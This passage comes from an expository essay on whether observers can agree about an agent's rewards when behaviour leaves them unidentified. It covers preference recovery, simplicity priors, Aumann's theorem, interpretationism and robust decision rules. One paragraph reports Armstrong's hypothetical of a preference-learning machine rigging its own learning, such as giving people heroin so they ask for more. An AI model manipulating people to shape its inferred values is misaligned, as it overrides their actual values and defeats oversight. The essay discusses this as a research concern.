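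Rolland and colleagues also consider reward functions that are weighted sums of a few known features. In their investment model, the features are a firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its new investment. Two firms were then enough to identify the weights exactly, whereas the model without this restriction had failed the rank test by a wide margin. The restriction rules out, among other things, any reward for good luck itself. Economists who accept this list of features will agree about the firms' aims. They may still disagree with an economist who suspects that managers also care about prestige, and the firms' investment decisions may not settle which features belong on the list.

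### Recovering a ranking from choices

Economists have studied a related problem with fewer assumptions about how people choose. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when preferences estimated from finitely many choices between two options converge to a person's true preference. They recover a ranking of the options, which doesn't have to include numbers for how much better one option is than another.

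They first consider a person who never chooses against her preference, though she may pick either option when she is indifferent. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The set of options is mathematically well behaved. (It is locally compact, separable and completely metrisable, as ordinary Euclidean space is.)
- The candidate preferences form a closed set and are locally strict. Local strictness means that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there are options arbitrarily close to $x$ and $y$ for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
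- The experiments eventually include options close to every possible option, and offer every pair of the options they use.

After every experiment, any number of analysts can each pick, by any method, a candidate preference that fits all the choices so far. If such a preference always exists, all their estimates converge to the same preference, which is the person's true one if that was among the candidates. This is a strong form of agreement, although it involves no priors or posteriors.

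The result fails without the requirement that the set be closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and no experiment offers exactly 0. An analyst could propose that the person's liking falls steeply between 0 and some tiny number and then rises again, so that 0 is as good as 1. This fits all the data if the tiny number is smaller than every option offered so far, and the analyst can keep moving it closer to 0 as new data come in. Each proposal is locally strict, but the proposals converge to a preference in which 0 ties with every other number. Chambers and colleagues show more generally that if every locally strict preference is a candidate, some sequence of estimates fits all the data and still converges to total indifference.

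They then allow the person to make mistakes. The experimenter draws pairs of options at random, using a distribution that covers every region and almost never produces a tie. The person chooses the option she prefers with a probability that is always above one half but can otherwise depend on the pair in any way. The estimate is the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest of her choices, and it converges in probability to her true preference. If the set of candidates isn't too rich, the number of choices needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the permitted failure probability.

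The analyst doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes or which pairs she finds difficult. This makes the result more robust than the rank conditions, which require knowing the exact form of the randomness in her choices. The remaining assumption, that she chooses what she prefers more often than not, also prevented lasting disagreement in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

The theorem avoids the dispute between $R_1$ and $R_2$ because its conclusion is weaker. If the options are complete trips, Ann and Bob will agree that the woman ranks the trip to the left above the trip to the right, as they already do. To learn more, they have to offer her more options, such as a walk left followed by a bus. Lotteries are especially informative because, for someone who maximises expected utility, a complete ranking of lotteries determines the utilities of the prizes up to an additive constant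 and a positive factor. This is why Amin and Singh could measure rewards by offering gambles.

Chambers and colleagues also apply the theorem to choices between streams of consumption. The person's utility is a discounted sum over dates, and marginal utility always lies between two fixed positive bounds. They suggest using such choices to recover discount factors, which most IRL methods assume the observer already knows.

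### Asking her, or looking inside

Asking the woman whether she likes the walk could also distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$, without any change to the roads. The conditional theorem covers this case if the record includes her answer and the shared model gives the probability of each answer under each reward function.

Suppose she says that she loves the walk left. If Ann and Bob both think she would say this with probability 0.9 under $R_1$ and 0.3 under $R_2$, the odds on $R_1$ triple for both. They move closer, Ann from 75% to 90% and Bob from 20% to 43%. But Bob might think that people who dread the gym often talk themselves into going. If he puts the probabilities at 0.5 under $R_1$ and 0.9 under $R_2$, his probability for $R_1$ falls to 12% while Ann's still rises to 90%, and the distance between them grows from 0.55 to 0.78. Hearing her repeat it every morning may not help, because each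 of them can explain the repetition too.

Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. An account that reverses both her wants and the way she expresses them fits her words equally well. Ann and Bob can agree to reject that account only if they share assumptions about how people talk.

That theorem does not cover evidence about an agent's internal workings, and the woman's enjoyment comes at different moments under $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose a brain scan shows a burst of activity at the left stop, just before she turns for home. Ann interprets this as pleasure left over from the walk out, which favours $R_1$. Bob interprets it as anticipation of the walk back, which favours $R_2$. They can agree on what the scan shows, but they still need a shared view of how such activity relates to what she values.

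Ann and Bob can test some of these views on comparisons that her choices have already settled. The bus mornings, for example, showed whether she prefers the walk left to the walk right, taken on their own. If her reports, or the activity in the scan, match her choices across many such comparisons, Ann and Bob have some reason to trust the same evidence on questions that choices can't settle, such as whether she enjoys walking at all. They must still assume that the evidence is as reliable on those questions as on the ones they could check.

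The smoker who says every day that he wishes he could quit would fail this test. His reports conflict with his choices, so an observer who takes his choices as the standard will conclude that his reports are unreliable, while one who takes his reports as the standard will conclude that his choices are full of mistakes. Both can describe everything he says and does equally well, so they would have to agree on the standard before his record could lead them to the same conclusion.

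## Could a shared prior settle what behaviour leaves open?

By the limit formula, Ann and Bob end up agreeing about the woman's rewards if and only if their priors split the true equivalence class in the same proportions. They could therefore reach agreement by adopting any shared prior before the first morning. But if they also want their agreement to reflect the woman's actual rewards, they need a reason to choose that prior over the others.

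### Simplicity

The best-known candidate for a prior that everyone could share goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and favours whatever a short program can produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a rough picture: the prior probability of a string of data is the chance that the machine would print it when fed random bits. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* applies the same idea to hypotheses. For reward functions, it gives the weights

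$$w_U(R) = 2^{-K_U(R)}$$

where $K_U(R)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $R$ on machine $U$.

Now suppose Ann uses machine $U$ and Bob uses a different machine, $V$. Each machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so a reward function's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant $c$, the length of the longer translator. Ann's and Bob's weights for any reward function therefore differ by a factor of at most $2^c$.

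This hardly matters for prediction. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1 can add another factor of $2^c$, so Ann's probability for any event in the woman's behaviour is at most $2^{2c}$ times Bob's, and vice versa. Their probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous, and their predictions merge by Blackwell–Dubins. There is even a limit to how much they can disagree along the way. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are their forecasts for morning $t$, then

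$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_A\big[D(a_t \,\|\, b_t)\big] \le 2c \ln 2$$

because the sum up to any morning is Ann's expectation of the logarithm of the ratio between her probability for the record and Bob's. With $c = 10$, the right-hand side is about 13.9. Each morning on which their forecasts differ by more than ten percentage points adds at least 0.02, so Ann expects fewer than 700 such mornings, however long they watch. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about errors: changing the machine changes their number only by a constant.

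Inside an equivalence class, the constant never goes away. $R_1$ and $R_2$ give every record the same probability, so the ratio between Ann's odds on $R_1$ over $R_2$ and Bob's stays at

$$\frac{w_U(R_1)/w_U(R_2)}{w_V(R_1)/w_V(R_2)} = 2^{[K_V(R_1)-K_U(R_1)]\,+\,[K_U(R_2)-K_V(R_2)]} \le 2^{2c}$$

For $c = 10$ the bound is about a million. If $R_1$ is ten bits shorter than $R_2$ on Ann's machine and ten bits longer on Bob's, Ann will end up 99.9% sure that the woman enjoys the walk left, and Bob 99.9% sure that she doesn't, although both followed the same recipe. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character. A real translator would be much longer, which makes the guarantee even weaker, though two machines may happen to rank $R_1$ and $R_2$ alike.

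Two sensible machines could rank $R_1$ and $R_2$ differently for simplicity because, as Neth points out, what counts as simple depends on which operations a language treats as basic. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, but on a "gruesome" machine the order is reversed. Likewise, $R_1$ seems simpler than $R_2$ to someone who lists rewards step by step, because it has only one nonzero reward, but a language with a single word for "an unpleasant errand that is a relief to finish" might describe $R_2$ more briefly. The gruesome machine's users will discover their mistake when they see the eleventh digit, but Ann and Bob have no comparable observation to settle which reward function is right.

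*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, and suggests lengthening the sequence by putting all of one's scientific knowledge before the data. That works for predicting the rest of the sequence, but it helps with $R_1$ and $R_2$ only if the added knowledge bears on them, and observations of more mornings in the same town do not bear on them.

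A universal prior can also mislead an agent that acts on it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses such a prior to choose its actions, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a bad choice of the machine that defines the prior can have drastic consequences. If the prior makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to disaster, it never departs and never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

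Ann and Bob could agree on a machine, but to justify their choice they would need a criterion for which machines are natural. They could require a short translator to some reference machine, though *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concedes that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. If they are also unsure of the behavioural model, a shared simplicity prior may make things worse, because it probably favours the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

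Even the guarantee that predictions will converge applies only to ideal observers, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Neth's main argument is that computable approximations to it do not always converge with one another. Observers who use these approximations might therefore lose the guarantee that made the choice of machine seem harmless.

### Talking it over

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The theorem can give the impression that Ann and Bob only need to keep talking to reach agreement.

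The proof groups all possible situations into cells for Ann, with two situations in the same cell exactly when she can't tell them apart, and does the same for Bob. Let $M$ be the smallest event containing the actual situation that is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for the event $E$ is $a$, then it is $a$ in every one of her cells inside $M$. Averaging over those cells gives $P(E \mid M) = a$. The same argument for Bob's posterior $b$ gives $P(E \mid M) = b$, so $a = b$.

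With two different priors, the same steps give only $P_A(E \mid M) = a$ and $P_B(E \mid M) = b$, where $a$ and $b$ can be any two probabilities.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior of 50% for $R_1$. Ann overhears a remark that is three times as likely if the woman enjoys the walk left, and goes up to 75%. Bob overhears a different remark that is four times as likely if she doesn't, and goes down to 20%. They tell each other these numbers, and because each knows the other started at 50%, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two remarks are independent given the woman's reward function, both arrive at odds of 3 to 4, or 43%.

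The observers in the main example also reach 75% and 20%, but from different priors and the same record. When Ann hears Bob's 20%, she learns about his prior but nothing about the woman. Ann and Bob lack the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, and within the class they have no evidence that could make up for its absence.

Bob's prior about gyms probably reflects friends who complained about theirs, which would make it private evidence. Ann and Bob should pool such evidence before calling their disagreement one of priors. But they need some earlier opinion about what complaints show to interpret a friend's complaint, and at some point they run out of evidence to exchange. Aumann's theorem applies only if they agree at that point.

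### A prior over values is not enough

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on one prior over reward functions. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this would help little, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in how to update the prior. Observers also need a behavioural model, which he calls a bridging law.

Agreeing about her behaviour as well wouldn't help. Ann and Bob could both give a 50% chance that the woman prefers left and a 50% chance that she will mostly go left. But if Ann gives a 90% chance that she will mostly take the walk she prefers, and Bob 10%, a record of mostly left turns takes them to 90% and 10% for "prefers left". To agree, they must share the whole joint distribution

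$$P(R, \pi) = P(R)\,P(\pi \mid R)$$

and not just its two margins.

People can easily underestimate how much goes into the second factor. In a follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and comes back. Normally this would be strong evidence that the person likes hot pot, but it shows very little if the restaurant belongs to a mobster to whom the customer owes money. It also shows less if the owner is the customer's boss, probation officer or child, for a different reason in each case.

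Simple one-line bridging laws, such as "people know exactly what they want and pursue it with a little random noise", are false. "People have an imperfect idea of what they want, and they are biased" is true, but nobody could update on it without knowing how the idea is imperfect and what the biases are. Armstrong concludes that a usable joint prior is essentially the same as the assumptions needed to escape his earlier result with Mindermann.

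Rohin Shah, who works on machines that learn what people want, disputed part of this. Armstrong had warned that a machine might rig its own learning, for instance by giving people heroin so that they ask for more. Shah replied that a machine that acts optimally on a fixed joint prior can't expect to rig its learning, because a Bayesian's expected posterior always equals the prior. He agreed that a bad prior and update rule would still cause trouble. An observer with a coherent joint prior can't expect to steer its own beliefs, but many joint priors are coherent, including Ann's and Bob's in the example above.

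An example from Armstrong shows why choosing a bridging law isn't purely technical. A man feels sick at the thought of strawberries, but if someone talked him into trying them a few times, they would become his favourite food. Another man refuses heroin, but would ask for more if someone forced it on him. If the bridging law is that people want whatever they ask for after trying it, then the first man wants strawberries and the second wants heroin. Most people would say the first man discovered something he likes and the second had his values overridden. Armstrong sees no way to get this result except by writing such judgements into the bridging law.

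### Learning the prior from other people

But part of a joint prior can come from experience. $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead to different behaviour when a bus comes. Suppose Ann and Bob have watched a thousand other women who walk left on 80% of ordinary mornings, and have seen what each does when a bus comes. If 700 of them still prefer left, Ann and Bob should both give $R_1$ a probability of about 70% for a new woman who has never had a bus. Their original odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 4 no longer matter much, because they have learned the share of $R_1$ women from a thousand cases, as they could learn a coin's bias from a thousand tosses.

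This is the best case for a shared prior, because the prior itself can be tested against evidence. It requires Ann and Bob to regard the new woman as a typical member of the group. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) grants that such methods work in some areas. For example, Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But he doubts that they work for everything people care about, because many values depend on a person's particular circumstances, and some outcomes have no precedent.

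The method also can't distinguish between two reward functions if no woman's choices ever do, as with $R_1$ and the version of $R_2$ that includes the missing reward for staying at the left stop. The odds between them are the same after observing a thousand women as after observing one.

### Picking the values that make her look most intelligent

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. She proposes to attribute to an agent the utility function that it pursues most intelligently. *PreDCA*, a summary of one version of the proposal, gives a formula that in simplified notation reads

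$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\,\big]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\xi$ is a simplicity prior over policies. The denominator is the chance that a policy drawn at random would serve $U$ at least as well as the agent does. A small chance means the agent is very good at pursuing $U$. The numerator penalises complicated utility functions, so one can't explain an agent by listing everything it does.

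The rule eliminates Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate explanations. Suppose an agent's policy takes 400 bits to describe, some utility function takes only 50, and a random policy has one chance in $2^{300}$ of serving that utility function as well as the agent's policy does. The utility function's ratio is then $2^{-50}/2^{-300} = 2^{250}$.

- If the agent wants nothing, every policy does as well, so the denominator is 1 and the ratio is below 1.
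- If it loves whatever it does, the denominator is about $2^{-400}$, but the utility function has to contain the whole policy, so the numerator is about $2^{-400}$ too and the ratio is about 1.
- If it hates whatever it does, nearly every other policy does better, and the ratio is about $2^{-400}$.

(*PreDCA* at first had the inequality the wrong way round, until a reader noticed. The rule would then have favoured utility functions that the agent serves badly.)

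The prior relies on an assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. This bridging law is controversial when applied to a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. Because he is much better at smoking than at quitting, his daily behaviour favours a utility function that rewards smoking. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational, and act differently once they learn about it. The smoker's policy also includes what he would do after learning more, or with better help, but Ann and Bob have seen only his past behaviour, which doesn't show this.

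The rule produces a tie for the walking woman. Every complete history in her town has the same total discounted reward under $R_1$ and $R_2$, so a random policy does as well as hers under one exactly when it does as well under the other. If Ann and Bob score reward functions, the complexity penalty breaks the tie, and the result again depends on the language. If they score utility functions over whole histories, as Kosoy does, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the same function in this town, so the question of whether she enjoys the walk left does not arise.

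The rule leaves several things to choose: the language that measures complexity, the prior over random policies, and the beliefs that the agent uses to form its expectations. A later version, which Kosoy calls the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, infers the beliefs as well:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M}\Big(\min_{\pi' :\; \mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi'}[U] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U, M)\Big)$$

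The machine $M$ defines the universal prior that the agent supposedly uses to predict its surroundings. The minimum is the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent's own. It replaces the chance that a random policy would do at least as well. Changing the language that measures complexity changes this score by at most a constant, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two utility functions with close scores. The inferred utility function may therefore still depend on the choice of language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves this problem open and expects stability only for policies that score very highly, since there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock".

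An agent's score also can't be much higher than the complexity of its own policy, so a short program that searches exhaustively for the best plan gets a low score even if it is very capable. Kosoy treats the formula as a starting point and expects to replace its complexity measure with one that also counts computing resources.

She did propose something close to the missing theorem. She conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, then the functions are locally equivalent, meaning that around every possible history one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. She has since marked the conjecture as false in that form, though she thinks another version might be true. A separate conjecture of hers is closer to Aumann's theorem. It holds that two agents that reason about the universe without giving their own viewpoint a special place will reach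 similar posteriors if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence.

### Is there anything left to know?

Suppose Ann and Bob have all the evidence. They know what the woman would choose in every possible environment and everything she would say about it, they have a complete record of her brain, and they agree on how to interpret it all. If two reward functions still fit equally well, is one of them really hers?

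Interpretationists would say it needn't be. Donald Davidson held that a person's beliefs and desires are what a fully informed interpreter would attribute to her while making as much sense of her as possible, a demand he called the principle of charity. Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do, and accepted that two interpretations could each capture such a pattern with no deeper fact to decide between them.

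The argument for this view starts from the fact that people talk about values to explain and predict one another, and that children learn the word "want" from what others say and do. If a supposed difference in values would never show up in what people say or do, under any circumstances, it is hard to say what it is a difference in. The zero meridian passes through Greenwich by convention, and no hidden fact makes that choice correct. On this view, a shared prior over the values that behaviour leaves open is also a convention, so Ann and Bob may pick whichever prior is convenient.

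Computer scientists have also used Dennett's ideas. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that combines a Solomonoff prior over utility functions with the assumption that an agent usually takes its best action and otherwise acts at random. An interpretationist can accept the arbitrary choice of universal machine that defines the prior more easily than someone who thinks the machine might favour the wrong answer.

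The view doesn't make every disagreement in this example a matter of convention. A bus or a landslide would separate $R_1$ from $R_2$, so an interpretationist has no reason to stop looking for evidence at the woman's front door. David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how all the physical facts about a man named Karl could determine his beliefs and desires, was more demanding than Dennett. He expected the right principles to leave only one good solution, and said that a proof of two perfect ones would show that some principle was still missing. But it is unclear which principles are right, because charity to the smoker's words and charity to his actions give opposite answers. If nothing decides between them, interpretationists have to say that there is no fact about whether he wants to smoke, although he would probably think there is one.

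De Font-Reaulx starts from the realist premise that values are facts about a person's mind, whether or not they show in behaviour. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if the cousin has never had occasion to show it. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. His choice is the same in both cases, but there is plainly a fact about which he wanted.

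An interpretationist can reply that Ben will give himself away when he opens the can. The realist's better argument is that values have a structure that explains choices, and two structures can produce the same choice. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

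If Miriam values catching the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, then the vaccination is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself. Someone who had no fear of the flu but enjoyed being vaccinated, and valued it at 15 for its own sake, would make the same appointment. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain does calculations like Miriam's. If it does, there is a fact about which of the two sets of values and beliefs produced the appointment, just as there is a fact about which of two programs produced a given output.

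He also thinks this structure provides evidence, because observers can infer one value from another. If Ann knows that the woman cares about her health and hates exercise, $R_2$ looks like a natural consequence, with the gym as a means to an end. This gives Ann a reason for her odds that a bare preference for short programs doesn't provide. But it can persuade Bob only if he accepts her starting points, which again come from some joint prior over values and behaviour.

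Interpretationists and realists disagree about whether a theorem is missing. For an interpretationist, the conditional theorem already covers everything there is to know about the woman's values, if it is applied to classes of reward functions that no admissible evidence can separate. On this view, Ann and Bob must first share a standard of charity, and if they don't, they are partly disagreeing about what "values" means. For a realist, the theorem is missing, because Ann and Bob may adopt a common prior, both become 99.9% sure of $R_1$, and still be wrong about how the woman feels on her way to the left stop. The woman herself may know that they are wrong.

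## When does the remaining disagreement change what one should do?

A friend planning the woman's mornings asks Ann and Bob which way to send her. Ann is 75% sure of $R_1$, under which the woman enjoys the walk left. Bob is 80% sure of $R_2$, under which she dislikes it but enjoys coming back. If she walks out and back as usual, Ann and Bob both recommend left, because the trip to the left is worth 1 more than the trip to the right under both $R_1$ and $R_2$.

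### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward function $R$ would produce in the long run. Let $g(R)$ be whatever someone wants to work out from the reward function, such as the best policies in a certain environment. The data are informative enough for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

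$$f(R) = f(R') \;\Rightarrow\; g(R) = g(R')$$

So $g$ must be constant on each equivalence class. Any two observers whose record determines the class will then agree about $g$, however they divide their probability within the class.

Most kinds of evidence pass this test if the aim is to choose well in the environment the evidence came from. Boltzmann choices, for example, leave potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution open, but neither affects which policies are best in that environment. One exception is an error-free ranking of possible futures. Suppose the woman always ranks the beach above the park and the park above staying in. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so her friend still can't tell whether she would prefer a guaranteed trip to the park or a bus that is equally likely to take her to the beach or back home.

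### Opposite advice

Now the bus from the earlier example comes back for a single morning. The friend has to book the stop the night before and can't reach her. As before, only the walk out counts. Walking right is worth 0 under both reward functions. Walking left is worth

$$\text{Ann: } 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-0.8) = 0.55$$

$$\text{Bob: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.8) = -0.44$$

Ann tells the friend to book the left stop and Bob tells her to book the right one, although they make the same predictions about every ordinary morning.

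The advice changes at a probability of 4/9 for $R_1$, where walking left is worth exactly 0. Two observers on the same side of 4/9 will book the same stop, however much their probabilities differ. For example, Ann's disagreement with someone who gives $R_1$ a probability of 50% makes no difference to the friend. So when evidence fails the test, only some of the disagreements within the class matter.

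The bus removes a step from the trip, but Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the odds can be just as damaging, even if everyone knows about it. Suppose sun and rain used to be equally likely, and the observers know that the walk left was worth 1 on average. Then the climate changes, so that 60% of mornings are sunny. The walk's average reward could now be any number. For example, it would be −5 if the walk were worth −29 in the sun and 31 in the rain, which still average to 1 at the old odds.

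Their theorem extends this to every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. For any average rewards one assigns to these pairs, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and has those averages in the new environment. The result covers any evidence that can be calculated from the agent's action values, including its choices. It requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, a change in the weather doesn't cause this problem, but the bus still does.

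### Can observers agree on a set?

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) call the prior over classes revisable and the prior within each class unrevisable. They suggest that a researcher who can't defend any particular unrevisable prior should keep one prior over the classes and combine it with every possible way of dividing probability within each class. She then updates all the resulting priors by Bayes' rule and reports the range of answers.

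In the example, the lowest probability a statement can have is the total probability of the classes whose members all satisfy it. The highest is the total probability of the classes with at least one member that satisfies it.

| | Ann, start | Ann, day 10 | Bob, start | Bob, day 10 | Both, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $R_1$ | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.999 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.995 | 0 to 1 |
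| Average reward for the walk left | −0.64 to 0.80 | −0.80 to 1.00 | −0.40 to 0.50 | −0.80 to 1.00 | −0.8 to 1 |
| Probability that the round trip left is better | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 1 |

Oddly, the first two ranges widen as the evidence comes in, because the record shifts probability from $R_3$, under which the walk left is worth 0, to a class whose members assign different values to that walk.

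Both ends of every range depend only on the probabilities of the classes. If the record reveals the class, these probabilities converge, and Ann and Bob end up reporting the same ranges. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove a related result for a single researcher. Her range of averages converges to the identified set if that set has no gaps. Otherwise, the range also covers the gaps. Here only −0.8 and 1 fit the woman's behaviour, but the range also includes 0.1, which is not her reward under either function.

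The same method fixes the problem Moon and Schorfheide found with ordinary Bayesian summaries, which led Ann and Bob to report sets that didn't overlap. If a reported set must have probability of at least 70% under *every* unrevisable prior, both have to report $\{R_1, R_2\}$.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also applied their method to the effects of monetary policy. When they assumed only the signs of certain effects, the conclusions of a standard Bayesian analysis came largely from the unrevisable prior. They take no position on whether to use one prior or many, and suggest reporting both sets of results. This seems sensible, because Ann may have heard the woman complain about the gym, and reporting only the ranges would leave out that knowledge.

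Another approach treats the identified set itself as the unknown. Andriy Norets and Xun Tang did this in 2014 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL, and Brendan Kline and Elie Tamer did it in 2016 for models defined by inequalities. Each class determines a set, so Ann's probabilities for classes are also probabilities for sets, and she needs no prior within a class. On day ten she gives a probability of 99.9% to "$R_1$ is one of the reward functions that fit", which is easy to mistake for the probability that $R_1$ is true. Giacomini and Kitagawa think Kline and Tamer's regions resemble their own, but object that those regions have no formal Bayesian interpretation and can be larger than necessary.

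Agreement on a set can also be nearly uninformative. The set here has two members only because Ann and Bob started with three candidates. If they allowed every potential, the walk left could have any reward, and both would report a range from minus infinity to infinity.

### A set is not yet a decision

Suppose the friend accepts that the truth is either $R_1$ or $R_2$ and doesn't want to rely on anyone's prior. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out the usual ways to choose in this case. One should first discard any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is never worse and sometimes better. Neither stop dominates the other, so the friend needs a further rule. Regret in the table is how much worse an option is than the best one under the same reward function.

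| | Worth under $R_1$ | Worth under $R_2$ | Worst case | Regret under $R_1$ | Regret under $R_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left stop | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the friend follows the *maximin* rule, she chooses the option with the best worst case and books the right stop. If she follows *minimax regret*, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret and books the left stop. If she maximises expected reward, she needs a probability for $R_1$, and Ann and Bob will give her different ones. Two people can therefore agree on the set and on every number in the table and still book different stops.

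Maximin is so cautious that the friend would book the right stop even if the left one were worth 1,000 under $R_1$ and −0.01 under $R_2$. It also has a problem specific to inferred rewards, because it depends on their absolute level. If 1 were added to every reward in $R_2$, no behaviour could reveal the change, but the left stop would be worth 0.2 under $R_2$ and the right stop 1. The worst cases would then be 0.2 for left and 0 for right, so maximin would favour the left stop.

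Minimax regret avoids this because it uses only differences between options, but it does depend on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards in $R_2$ were twice as large, the left stop's largest regret would be 1.6, and the friend should book the right stop. Ann and Bob can rule out the doubled rewards only because they know $\beta$.

A more common complaint is that options nobody would choose can affect the decision. Suppose there is a third stop, and the walk there is worth −1 under $R_1$ and 0.5 under $R_2$. Its largest regret is 2, so the friend won't book it. But because it is worth 0.5 under $R_2$, adding it raises the left stop's largest regret to 1.3. The right stop's largest regret is still 1, so the friend switches from left to right.

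*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) prefers maximin partly because this dependence on other options also complicates the calculation. If the uncertainty about each step is separate from the rest, one can find the maximin plan by working backwards one step at a time. With inferred rewards, though, the uncertainty about different steps is usually linked. Suppose the friend ignores this on an ordinary morning and takes the worst reward for each step. She will combine −0.8 for the walk left, from $R_2$, with 0 for the walk back, from $R_1$. She will then send the woman right, although the trip left is better under both reward functions.

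Manski points out that minimax regret favours splitting the choice when possible, as when a planner can give different patients different treatments. If the friend had nine bus mornings to book, she would book the left stop for five and the right stop for four. Her maximum average regret would then be 0.44 per morning, compared with 0.8 if she always booked the left stop. For a single morning she could toss a weighted coin, but the woman would still end up at one stop or the other.

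Even under maximin, the best policy can be to choose at random. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), either of two actions might turn out to be worthless, so neither guarantees any reward on its own. The policy with the best worst case chooses each with probability one half, which guarantees half the possible reward on average.

A compromise is to use probabilities for the classes and the worst case only within each class. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) computes rules of this kind, called robust Bayes or $\Gamma$-minimax rules, for people who choose their strategy before they see the data. One can also apply the idea after seeing the data. If the bus came before the first ordinary morning, Ann's worst-case expected regret would be 0.76 for the left stop and 0.80 for the right, so she would book left. Bob's would be 0.71 and 0.50,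 so he would book right. By day ten the figures are about 0.80 and 1.00 for both, so both book left. Evidence brings their choices together because the rule doesn't use the part of their priors that evidence can't change.

A real record is also short. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews minimax-regret rules that deal with sampling error and partial identification together.

### Minimising the worst loss

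Most IRL methods do none of this. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that these methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, the set of all reward functions that fit the evidence, and act as if it were the true one. This works when the guess happens to be right. At the bus stop, it could lead to either booking, with no warning that the other was equally consistent with the data.

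Lazzati and Metelli propose to choose whatever minimises the worst loss:

$$x^\star \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}}\; L(R, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible set and $L(R, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is true. If $x$ is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy, this is minimax regret. They call the smallest achievable worst loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for a given use. It is 0 on an ordinary morning and 0.8 for the bus if the friend doesn't toss a coin. This measure answers their main criticism of Skalse and colleagues' test, which shows whether ambiguity can cause a loss but not how large the loss could be.

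Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one such problem, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$ that any feasible reward function allows, and returns the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, so the error is at most $(M-m)/2$. For the two bus stops, $M = 1$ and $m = -0.8$, so Rob-ReL estimates that left is better by 0.1, with an error of at most 0.9.

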